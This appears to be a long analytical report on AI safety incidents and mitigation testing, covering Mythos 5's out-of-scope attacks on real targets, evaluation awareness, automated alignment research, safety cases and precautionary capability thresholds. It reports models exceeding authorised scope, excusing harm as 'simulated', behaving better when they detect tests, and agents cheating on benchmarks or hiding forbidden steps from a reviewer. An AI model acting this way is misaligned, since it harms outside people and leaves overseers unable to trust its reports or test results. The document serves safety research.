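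A separate incident helps to distinguish the two explanations. In July 2026 AISI ran its own cybersecurity test of Mythos 5 and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. An accidental connection can't explain those actions, and neither can the situation alone. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed one run from a chosen point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. AISI also found that Mythos 5 continued after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

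In the blackmail case, Claude Opus 4 behaved worse when it said the situation was real. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, by contrast, every model that did serious harm had first said that something about the situation was fake. A model's claim to be in a simulation therefore doesn't explain much about its behaviour by itself.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) suggests a better way to set out such a dispute. It adapts methods from aviation to look for a chain of causes in three places: the system, including its training; the context, including its instructions and tools; and errors in how the agent understands its situation or decides what to do. Anthropic's incidents have causes in all three. The open connection was a necessary cause, and Anthropic is probably right that sealed tests would have prevented all four incidents. But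 the connection would have mattered much less with a model that stopped to ask whether it was allowed to use it. In its July account, Anthropic correctly identified the misconfiguration but should not have given it most of the blame.

### The search in the training records

Anthropic also searched the training data for the origin of the biased reasoning. Mild forms appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% near the end. This decline suggests that the tasks were not consistently rewarding the habit, since that should have made it more common. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the websites it was using were simulated. The websites were in fact simulated, so training may have taught the model to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure, though this hypothesis is unconfirmed.

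A decision during Mythos 5's development gives a stronger clue to the cause. Anthropic trained two versions of the model. The first was trained on a few early alignment environments, which reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a task without breaking the rules. The second was trained without them and with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic chose the second version, which employees found much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the gap was within the normal variation between runs.

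Anthropic later went back to a version saved midway through the training and continued from there with a wider set of alignment environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased, the resulting model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 5.2 for the saved version and 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The new model and the released one both started from the same saved version, so comparing them is better than comparing separate generations of models. Anthropic now calls leaving the environments out a mistake. The experiment identifies a missing protection but doesn't show where the bias came from.

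All of these conclusions except AISI's come from the company whose models misbehaved. METR doesn't appear to have published findings from its own investigation of the four incidents by early December 2026. Its report of 5 November was about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes was a separate project. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of a wider risk assessment, based only on the text of Anthropic's internal report. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of serious incidents to examine what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment gave rise to them. For Mythos 5, Anthropic has a partial explanation of the motives and a less complete one of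 how they arose. It has published the record of the most serious incident, so outsiders can test its interpretation.

### Can a fix work if the explanation is wrong?

In public health, for example, London's sewer authorities believed in the late 1840s that foul air spread cholera, so they flushed waste out of the sewers and into the Thames. Many people drank water from the river, and the policy probably made the epidemic worse. In the 1860s the same mistaken theory helped justify new sewers that carried the waste far downstream. These worked because they happened to reduce contamination of drinking water, the real route of infection. The city's last major outbreak, in 1866, struck a district that the new system didn't yet serve.

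A developer can trust some fixes without knowing the cause. Sealing a test off from the internet protects outsiders whether the model is confused, reckless or malicious, provided the seal holds. A fix that works by changing the model's decisions depends much more on the explanation. In one experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A developer who believed that the model had misunderstood its instructions might clarify them once at the start, and the clarification could lose its effect long before the end of a run lasting more than ten hours.

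The explanation also matters when a developer decides where else to apply a fix and when to remove it. If Anthropic had only secured its tests, Mythos 5's successors might have shown the same behavior in work that requires internet access. A team that can't choose between two explanations can look for a situation in which they predict different results. For Mythos 5, adding signs that the situation was real created such a case. If the team can't find one, it would be safer to keep the protections needed under both explanations.

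Anthropic has also started testing new models for the behaviour itself. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, lists a check in the November 2026 safety documentation on whether a model tends to publish harmful content to public software registries. That check is useful whichever explanation is right, but a model could pass it and still have the underlying bias, which might show up in a task unrelated to software packages.

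## How can anyone tell that a new mitigation works?

After applying a fix, a developer usually runs the model again and counts the failures. If there are none, the fix may have worked, or the failure may be too rare to have turned up yet. The developer can work out with simple arithmetic how many runs it takes to tell the difference.

### When no failures appear

Suppose a model fails in each run with probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, a failure rate above 3/n would produce no failures in n runs less than about 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore take 3/n as the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs, and call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All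 Right?* (1983), because people can mistake a small trial without side effects for proof that a treatment has none.

If a fault appeared once in 10,000 runs before a fix and not at all in 3,000 runs afterwards, the 95% upper bound on its rate is now 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the rate observed before the fix, so the team hasn't shown that the fault is any rarer. Even if the fix did nothing, there would be a 74% chance of 3,000 clean runs. The team needs about 30,000 clean runs to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, and about 300,000 to bring it down to 1 in 100,000. If the fault appears once in n runs after the fix, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the team needs about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000.

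These figures treat the original rate as known, but one sighting in 10,000 runs fits a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 400,000. Suppose the fix did nothing and the model failed just once across 10,000 runs before the fix and 30,000 after it. There is a one in four chance that the failure came before the fix, in which case the fix would look effective by luck alone. To make a fair comparison, the team should also run the old version many more times, if it can do so safely.

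A chatbot can produce 30,000 short answers quickly. But if an agent works on each task for ten hours, 30,000 runs take 300,000 hours, or twelve and a half days with 1,000 copies running at once.

The runs also have to be independent. If 3,000 runs consist of 100 tasks repeated 30 times each, and the fault depends on the task, the team has closer to 100 trials and a bound of 3%. Runs also aren't independent if the agents can exchange messages, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face. Someone also has to notice every failure. If a monitor catches only half of them, the bound doubles. Detectors for rare distress among users have the same problem.

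A team can test a mitigation with fewer runs if it finds a situation in which the failure is common. In Anthropic's simulation of its most serious break-in, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. At that rate, the chance of ten runs in a row without such an action is about 1 in 10 million, so even a short test can show that a fix has changed something. The result applies only to that situation, though, and the model may behave differently in ordinary use.

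### Training on the test

Developers may also be tempted to train a model on an evaluation built from past incidents. If they use the same cases to train the model and test the fix, a good score may show only that the model has learned those cases. Even without such training, if a team tries 50 fixes and keeps the one with the highest score, that score partly reflects luck and how well the fix happens to suit that particular test, as well as the fix's quality.

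The usual protection is a held-out test, which nobody uses while developing the fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed fixes by repeatedly improving a model's score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The improvement carried over to other tests when the agents used three to five benchmarks that measured the same fault in different ways, but not when they used only one.

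Records of the same incident have a lot in common, so a test is too easy if a team develops a fix on most of them and tests it on the rest. A developer with four incidents could instead use three to develop the fix and hold out the fourth for the test. The held-out incident can be used for only one test, because a team that revises the fix after a poor result has started to use that incident for development.

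Held-out tests still cover only faults that somebody has thought of. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as its models showed in the break-ins. It still finds the most worrying behaviour difficult to identify before release.

### Evaluation awareness

A held-out test doesn't help if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better for that reason. Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Roughly speaking, a score of 0.83 means that, given one test and one real conversation, the model would pick out the test 83% of the time.

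Models have become much more capable since then. The increase that OpenAI recorded for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't directly comparable with these scores, because Needham and colleagues asked models whether they were looking at a test, while developers often count the times a model mentions testing unprompted. These counts are likely to be too low, because models may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

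Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is evidence that it can. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI and elsewhere, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Schoen and colleagues couldn't rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

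A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it classifies as real and 1% of the runs it classifies as tests. Before a fix, it recognises 20% of tests, so the developer measures misbehaviour in 8.2% of test runs. The fix changes neither rate, but the extra training teaches the model to recognise 90% of tests. The developer now measures 1.9% and reports that misbehaviour has fallen by more than three quarters, although customers see no improvement.

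A developer can guard against this by measuring awareness before and after a fix. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any fix that made the model more aware of being in a test. OpenAI has recommended that developers track awareness during training and block further progress when it reaches a set level, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The right level isn't obvious. In the invented example, 20% awareness hardly affects the result, but if a model misbehaves only when it doesn't detect that it's being observed, 20% could hide much of the misbehavior.

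Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports a more extreme worry from David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he left the company. He fears that models may aim for good scores on alignment tests and then behave completely differently in use, though he gave no measurement of this. Awareness of being tested can also distort results in the other direction. A model that thinks nothing is real, as Anthropic's models claimed to think in the simulated break-in, might behave worse in a test than in real use.

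The best check is to compare test results with monitored real use. If a mitigation halves how often a fault occurs in the test, it should do about the same in real use, provided the fault is common enough there to measure. For rare faults, the developer still needs tens of thousands of runs.

### Replays and hindsight

Developers often test a new monitor by running it on the records of an old incident, as OpenAI did with the attack on Hugging Face. In that test, the monitors gave more than 30 hours of warning, but OpenAI had improved them after the attack using what it had learned from it. The people who designed the test also knew which behaviour mattered and roughly where in the records to find it. Only a very bad monitor would fail such a test, so passing it is weaker evidence than it first appears.

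The result also depends on how often the monitor raises false alarms. A monitor that flagged every session would have caught the agents even earlier. To interpret the 30 hours of warning, one would want to run the same monitor on harmless sessions from the same weeks and count the false alarms. A warning also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff didn't act on the alert of 27 June.

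When a developer reruns the model itself to test a safeguard, the model may not repeat the unwanted action, as OpenAI noted about replays of its long-running model. If the model happens to behave well, the run hasn't tested whether the safeguard catches the action, so the developer shouldn't count it as a success.

Hindsight is easier to avoid when there are many incidents. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, reports that by late October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The company could adjust its monitors using half of those incidents and publish how they perform on the other half. It could also freeze the monitors' design on a set date and report how they perform on all incidents discovered later.

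A developer can also ask people to look for weaknesses that no incident has revealed. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October with tighter security. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. A replay of the July attack might have missed all of them, because the agents in July didn't necessarily use them. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test its containment. A failure to find weaknesses is less evidence of security when the testers are less skilled than the models that the system has to contain.

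### Harm that moves elsewhere

A mitigation can reduce the problem it targets and cause another. A model trained not to flatter may become needlessly harsh, and one trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones. An agent that can no longer submit a web form might send the same claim by email. Restricting a model may also send some of its users to a competitor with weaker protections. The developer's own figures would then improve, but total harm might not fall.

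Chen and colleagues point out that mitigating one alignment failure can worsen another. For example, consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer when irrelevant details of a question change, which can make it resist flattery. But it can also reinforce any bad tendency the model already has. So when the researchers worked on a model close to those Anthropic releases, they treated ten failures together and rejected any fix that made one of them significantly worse or led the model to refuse more harmless requests.

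A result that is "not significantly worse" can hide a real loss. Suppose a model answers 70% of 500 questions correctly. The 95% margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so a fix that lowered the score by three points could easily pass. Medical researchers who want to show that a cheaper drug is no worse than the standard one decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. A developer could do the same for the behaviour it doesn't want a fix to damage.

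### Automated repair

Chen and colleagues' study is a useful test of what a developer can achieve with good measurement. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, which they call automated alignment researchers, devise the fixes. Anthropic's research blog gives the study a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which omits the qualification "well-characterized" from the paper's title. That qualification is important because every failure in the study already had several benchmarks.

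The ten failures were:

- sycophancy;
- complying with harmful requests that use special wording to get past a model's refusals;
- following instructions hidden in documents or other data;
- seeking power;
- deception;
- making claims that a source doesn't support;
- social bias;
- violating privacy;
- reward hacking;
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitor then checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their results and built on one another's work.

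The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the fix had closed. If a model went from 60% to 90% on a benchmark, the fix closed three quarters of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results and then takes a root. A fix that closed 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 43%. If it made no progress on the last one, it would score zero. This made it hard for an agent to succeed by exploiting one benchmark.

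For each of the ten failures, the agents' highest-scoring fix beat the original model on a held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI system holds conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The selected fixes reduced the target behaviour in almost every version of that audit, and they still worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The agents mostly trained the small models on answers selected from those models' own output, so the improvement didn't come from imitating a better-behaved model.

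Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they proposed 30, covering seven of the failures. In all seven, the agents' best fix closed more of the gap than the best human one. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the humans. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

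The comparison favored the agents. The humans couldn't see how an idea performed and improve it, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by three points, the top score would be about eight points too high. The scoring was also harsh on ideas that nobody had a chance to adjust, since an idea that helped on all but one benchmark scored zero. Chen and colleagues accept most of this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that humans choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and humans refine what the agents find.

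The cost makes this division of labour attractive. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the humans received $150 an hour. Five agents working the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training, while one researcher working eight hours would cost $1,200. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) and excluded those attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The true rate could be higher because the final judge of suspected cheating was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and it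 may overlook the same problems they do.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours developing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues reported the same audit score that the agent had been trying to improve, so this result is weaker evidence than the held-out tests on small models.

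Chen and colleagues recognise that none of this helps much with a newly observed failure. Without a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. A failure that appears only after days of work would also take too long to test hundreds of times. Chen and colleagues want better methods for estimating very low failure rates, and a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test that the model can't easily recognise as a test. They also haven't checked whether their fixes survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, as a fix in a commercial model would have to.

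*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes what could go wrong if developers hand agents research that is harder to check. Even if the agents aren't attempting sabotage, their work may contain systematic errors that neither they nor humans notice. The developer would then be confident that it had succeeded when it had failed. Chen and colleagues argue that their task is safer because fixes are judged against benchmarks chosen in advance. That is a good answer for sycophancy, which researchers have measured in many ways. For an unfamiliar failure, someone has to design the benchmark first, and an error in it would affect every fix that the agents developed with it.

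### Claims, arguments and evidence

No single test settles whether a mitigation works, so a developer has to combine several imperfect ones. A safety case is a way of doing this openly. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The method has three parts, which a simple case for an agent that fills in web forms can illustrate:

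- Claim: when customers use the agent through the company's browser, it will almost never send a public authority a factual statement that no person has approved.
- Argument: software outside the model holds every form addressed to an authority until someone approves it, so the protection works even if the model behaves badly.
- Evidence: in 3,000 trial submissions to the websites of 300 authorities, the software held every form.

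Writing the case out this way shows readers which parts to challenge. By the rule of three, up to 1 form in 1,000 could still get through, which could mean 200 unapproved statements a year if agents submit 200,000 such forms. If failures depend on the website, the company has only 300 independent trials, and the bound rises to 1%, or 2,000 statements a year. The argument also assumes that people read a statement before approving it, which the evidence doesn't test. The company could respond by testing more websites, observing how people approve forms, or claiming less.

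Developers most easily leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the safety claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a published framework that had no such argument and rested the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly on evidence. Test results alone can't support that claim. Someone has to explain why the tests were hard enough, why the model performed as well as it could, and why attackers couldn't get more out of it than the testers did.

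### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Most work on safety cases for AI concerns the decision to release a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that a case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

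The initial guidelines include three kinds of technical measures. To keep the model from learning bad habits in training, developers should use both agents and people to check training data, penalise attempts to exploit an RL environment, and hide the model's chain of thought from the systems that grade it. To contain the model, they should strengthen the isolated environments it works in and have versions of the model from the current run look for gaps. They should also monitor the model as it works and store records of its actions that nobody can alter. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI wants this monitoring to have high recall, meaning that it catches most misaligned actions but usually raises more false alarms.

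The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports other recommendations in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Several senior people, such as a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The executives in charge of a run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect this. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace everything they have used a misaligned model for, such as producing training data or grading other models, so that they can undo its influence.

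These measures are sensible, and several respond directly to OpenAI's failures over the summer. But they aren't yet a safety case, because a developer could carry out all of them without saying what level of risk it claims to have reached or why the measures are enough to reach it. To make the monitoring recommendation part of a safety case, for example, a developer would need to state what share of dangerous actions the monitor has to catch, then show that it catches that share on incidents that weren't used to build it. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

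### The danger of paper safety

Feakins and colleagues wrote their critique before OpenAI published its guidelines. They work in safety assurance, the field that developed safety cases. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In that tradition, engineers start a safety case when they design a system and keep working on it until the system goes out of service. They identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, change the design to reduce the risk and revise the case as they learn more.

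Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have dropped much of the method behind it. In most of the work they review, researchers argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aviation, where engineers consider an aircraft safe because of careful decisions throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", the field's term for a document that approves a decision someone has already made.

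Researchers recommend safety cases for AI because the method has worked in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues think this record offers little support if the AI version leaves out the practices that made the method work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's objection applies to the version without those practices.

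Their critique is convincing about when a case should begin. Many failures began in training, with a badly chosen reward or a flawed environment, and a case that starts with the finished model would miss the best evidence about them. OpenAI's guidelines move in the direction they recommend, but cover only reinforcement learning. The company now also requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its public release. To meet the older standard, those reviews would have to form one continuous case, in which something learned from users could overturn a conclusion reached in training.

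It is less clear that the aircraft comparison works. An engineer can calculate how a thicker wing spar affects the load a wing will bear, but nobody can calculate how a change to an RL environment will affect a model's honesty. AI developers rely on tests of the finished model partly because they can't infer its behaviour from how they built it. Feakins and colleagues still believe that established methods carry over directly.

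Long (2026), a doctoral student in the same safety assurance community at the University of York, is more doubtful in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Assurance normally begins by defining the boundary between the system and its surroundings, and the conditions in which people will use it. Long argues that applying these steps to a highly capable AI system soon raises unsolved scientific problems. A carmaker can list the roads, speeds and weather for which it designed a self-driving car, but a general-purpose agent takes on whatever its users ask. It may also change its surroundings as it works, as OpenAI's agents did when they set up message boards.

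An assessment that began in November 2026 suggests how hard the evidence will be to obtain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo Research will examine four claims about whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company: that training didn't encourage this, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Investigators can check the claim about internal use against existing records, if any attempts would have left traces. The claim about demanding tests is harder to establish, because a model that recognised the tests could pass them all.

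## When should a developer act before a risk is established?

Evidence good enough for a safety case can take months to gather, and a developer has to decide what to do with the model in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of problem the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Measures adopted early may turn out to be unnecessary, ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may mean acting too late.

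The report was written with governments in mind, but developers face the same choice and have less time to make it. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on a new model after a few days of test results.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose a developer tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the result is unclear. The developer could add protections only once somebody has shown that the danger is real, or add them unless somebody has shown that it is absent. Developers who follow the second rule usually say that they "cannot rule out" the risk.

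Anthropic's May 2025 policy contained the second rule. It required stronger protections if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. A gap in the evidence was therefore enough to justify the protections, and an employee who wanted to leave them off had to show that the model was well short of the threshold.

Taken literally, the rule would stop everything, because nobody can prove that a model will never help anyone do harm. It needs a stated margin and a limited list of risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits the list with five criteria: a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The last criterion is much of the reason to act early. A developer can wait and see when a harm can be undone, as with ChatGPT's goblins, but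 it may not get a second attempt with an epidemic.

The requirement that a risk be measurable is harder to apply to newly observed failures, which often have no test yet. In 2025 OpenAI put long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards in a separate group for further research because they did not yet meet all five criteria. OpenAI's failures in the summer of 2026 had as much to do with those two risks as with hacking skill. The precautionary rule is therefore least useful for risks whose science is still unsettled.

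### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), were meant for a model that could substantially help people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing them when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. The company activated them when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that this model needed them.

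TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who worried that a model could help a novice like Timothy McVeigh make a weapon far more destructive than the bomb he used on a government building in Oklahoma City in 1995.

Some of the evidence came from a small trial, whose design is described in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to the technical primer *Claude 4*, the first group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 percentage points, so access to the model multiplied the score by 2.53. Anthropic's limit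 for acceptable risk was 2.8, and the company considered 2.53 too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

With groups this small, the ratio is very uncertain. If the 13-point margins are 95% intervals, the true ratio could be between about 1.4 and 4.4. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under its ordinary protections, scored 1.70, but on the same assumption its range would extend to about 3. If so, the trial alone could not have distinguished the two models, and Anthropic must have relied on other tests and judgement. Ho and Berg, of the research organisation Epoch AI, asked exactly how the company had reached its conclusion from its evaluations.

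Anthropic kept the new measures narrow. The filters targeted extended help with these weapons, and Anthropic accepted that they might still let through single facts available elsewhere, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which slows a thief because the weights are a very large file.

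Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but its announcement did not specify what result would be enough. Without such a condition, a precaution can easily become permanent. Anthropic has since changed its policy. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of a later Anthropic safety report, notes that since February 2026 the company has put less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall assessments of risk.

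### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code for its users. The company defines "High" biological capability as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the product could do this, but OpenAI applied the protections for the High level.

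OpenAI reasoned in part that its previous models were already close to the threshold and that each improvement looked minor by itself. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one may never notice that it has crossed the threshold. Ten successive gains of 7%, for example, nearly double a capability.

The test results were mixed. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that didn't refuse requests, and rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could considerably help graduate students and other researchers with laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and the agent made mistakes that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. The experts were most concerned about resourceful, persistent novices. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, gave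 the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. In a separate test of solving problems in virology experiments, the agent did no better than its predecessors.

Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who couldn't say for sure that one of the company's models would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive protections. OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5 the following month.

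### GPT-6 Astra

The third case went further because OpenAI acted during development. Its framework requires sufficient protections before release for a model at the High level, and during development for a model at the next level, Critical.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

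OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported that the assessment was preliminary and that the company had not yet classified Astra as Critical.

It did so 25 days later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on that too. In expert-led sessions, it also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and developed attacks using them. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections.

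If OpenAI had waited for these results before tightening its controls, it would have spent those 25 days developing a Critical model under weaker ones. Nobody can say whether that would have led to an incident. One confirmed suspicion also doesn't show how often such suspicions are right.

OpenAI could settle the question about Astra in under a month because researchers can test hacking directly, on real software in an isolated environment. Biological risk is harder to test because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes thorough studies of AI's effect on weapons development as rare, expensive and limited by law and ethics. Developers also withhold some results because they are sensitive. The report concludes that it is unclear whether existing biological and chemical evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk.

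### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public attempt to fill this gap is a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a laboratory to work alone on five tasks. Together, the tasks model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Claude Opus 4 was one of those models, so the trial is directly relevant to Anthropic's decision.

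The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. More people in that group also reached each intermediate step, except for one of the 22 tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, or more than doubled it.

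This range is too wide to show whether the precaution was justified. Because few people succeeded without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the central tasks. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% at the usual 5% significance level.

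Someone who demands proof of danger could cite the trial as a reason to drop the protections, but a developer that has to rule the danger out would keep them, because a doubling is still possible. The top of the interval, 2.62, isn't comparable to Anthropic's limit of 2.8, because Anthropic's trial scored written plans, whereas Hong and colleagues measured success in the laboratory.

The laboratory tasks also differed from the feared scenario in ways that could make the result too high or too low. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier than a real attempt. But they could work only in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, while a determined person might continue for a year. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The developers' Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial but had no authority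 over its design.

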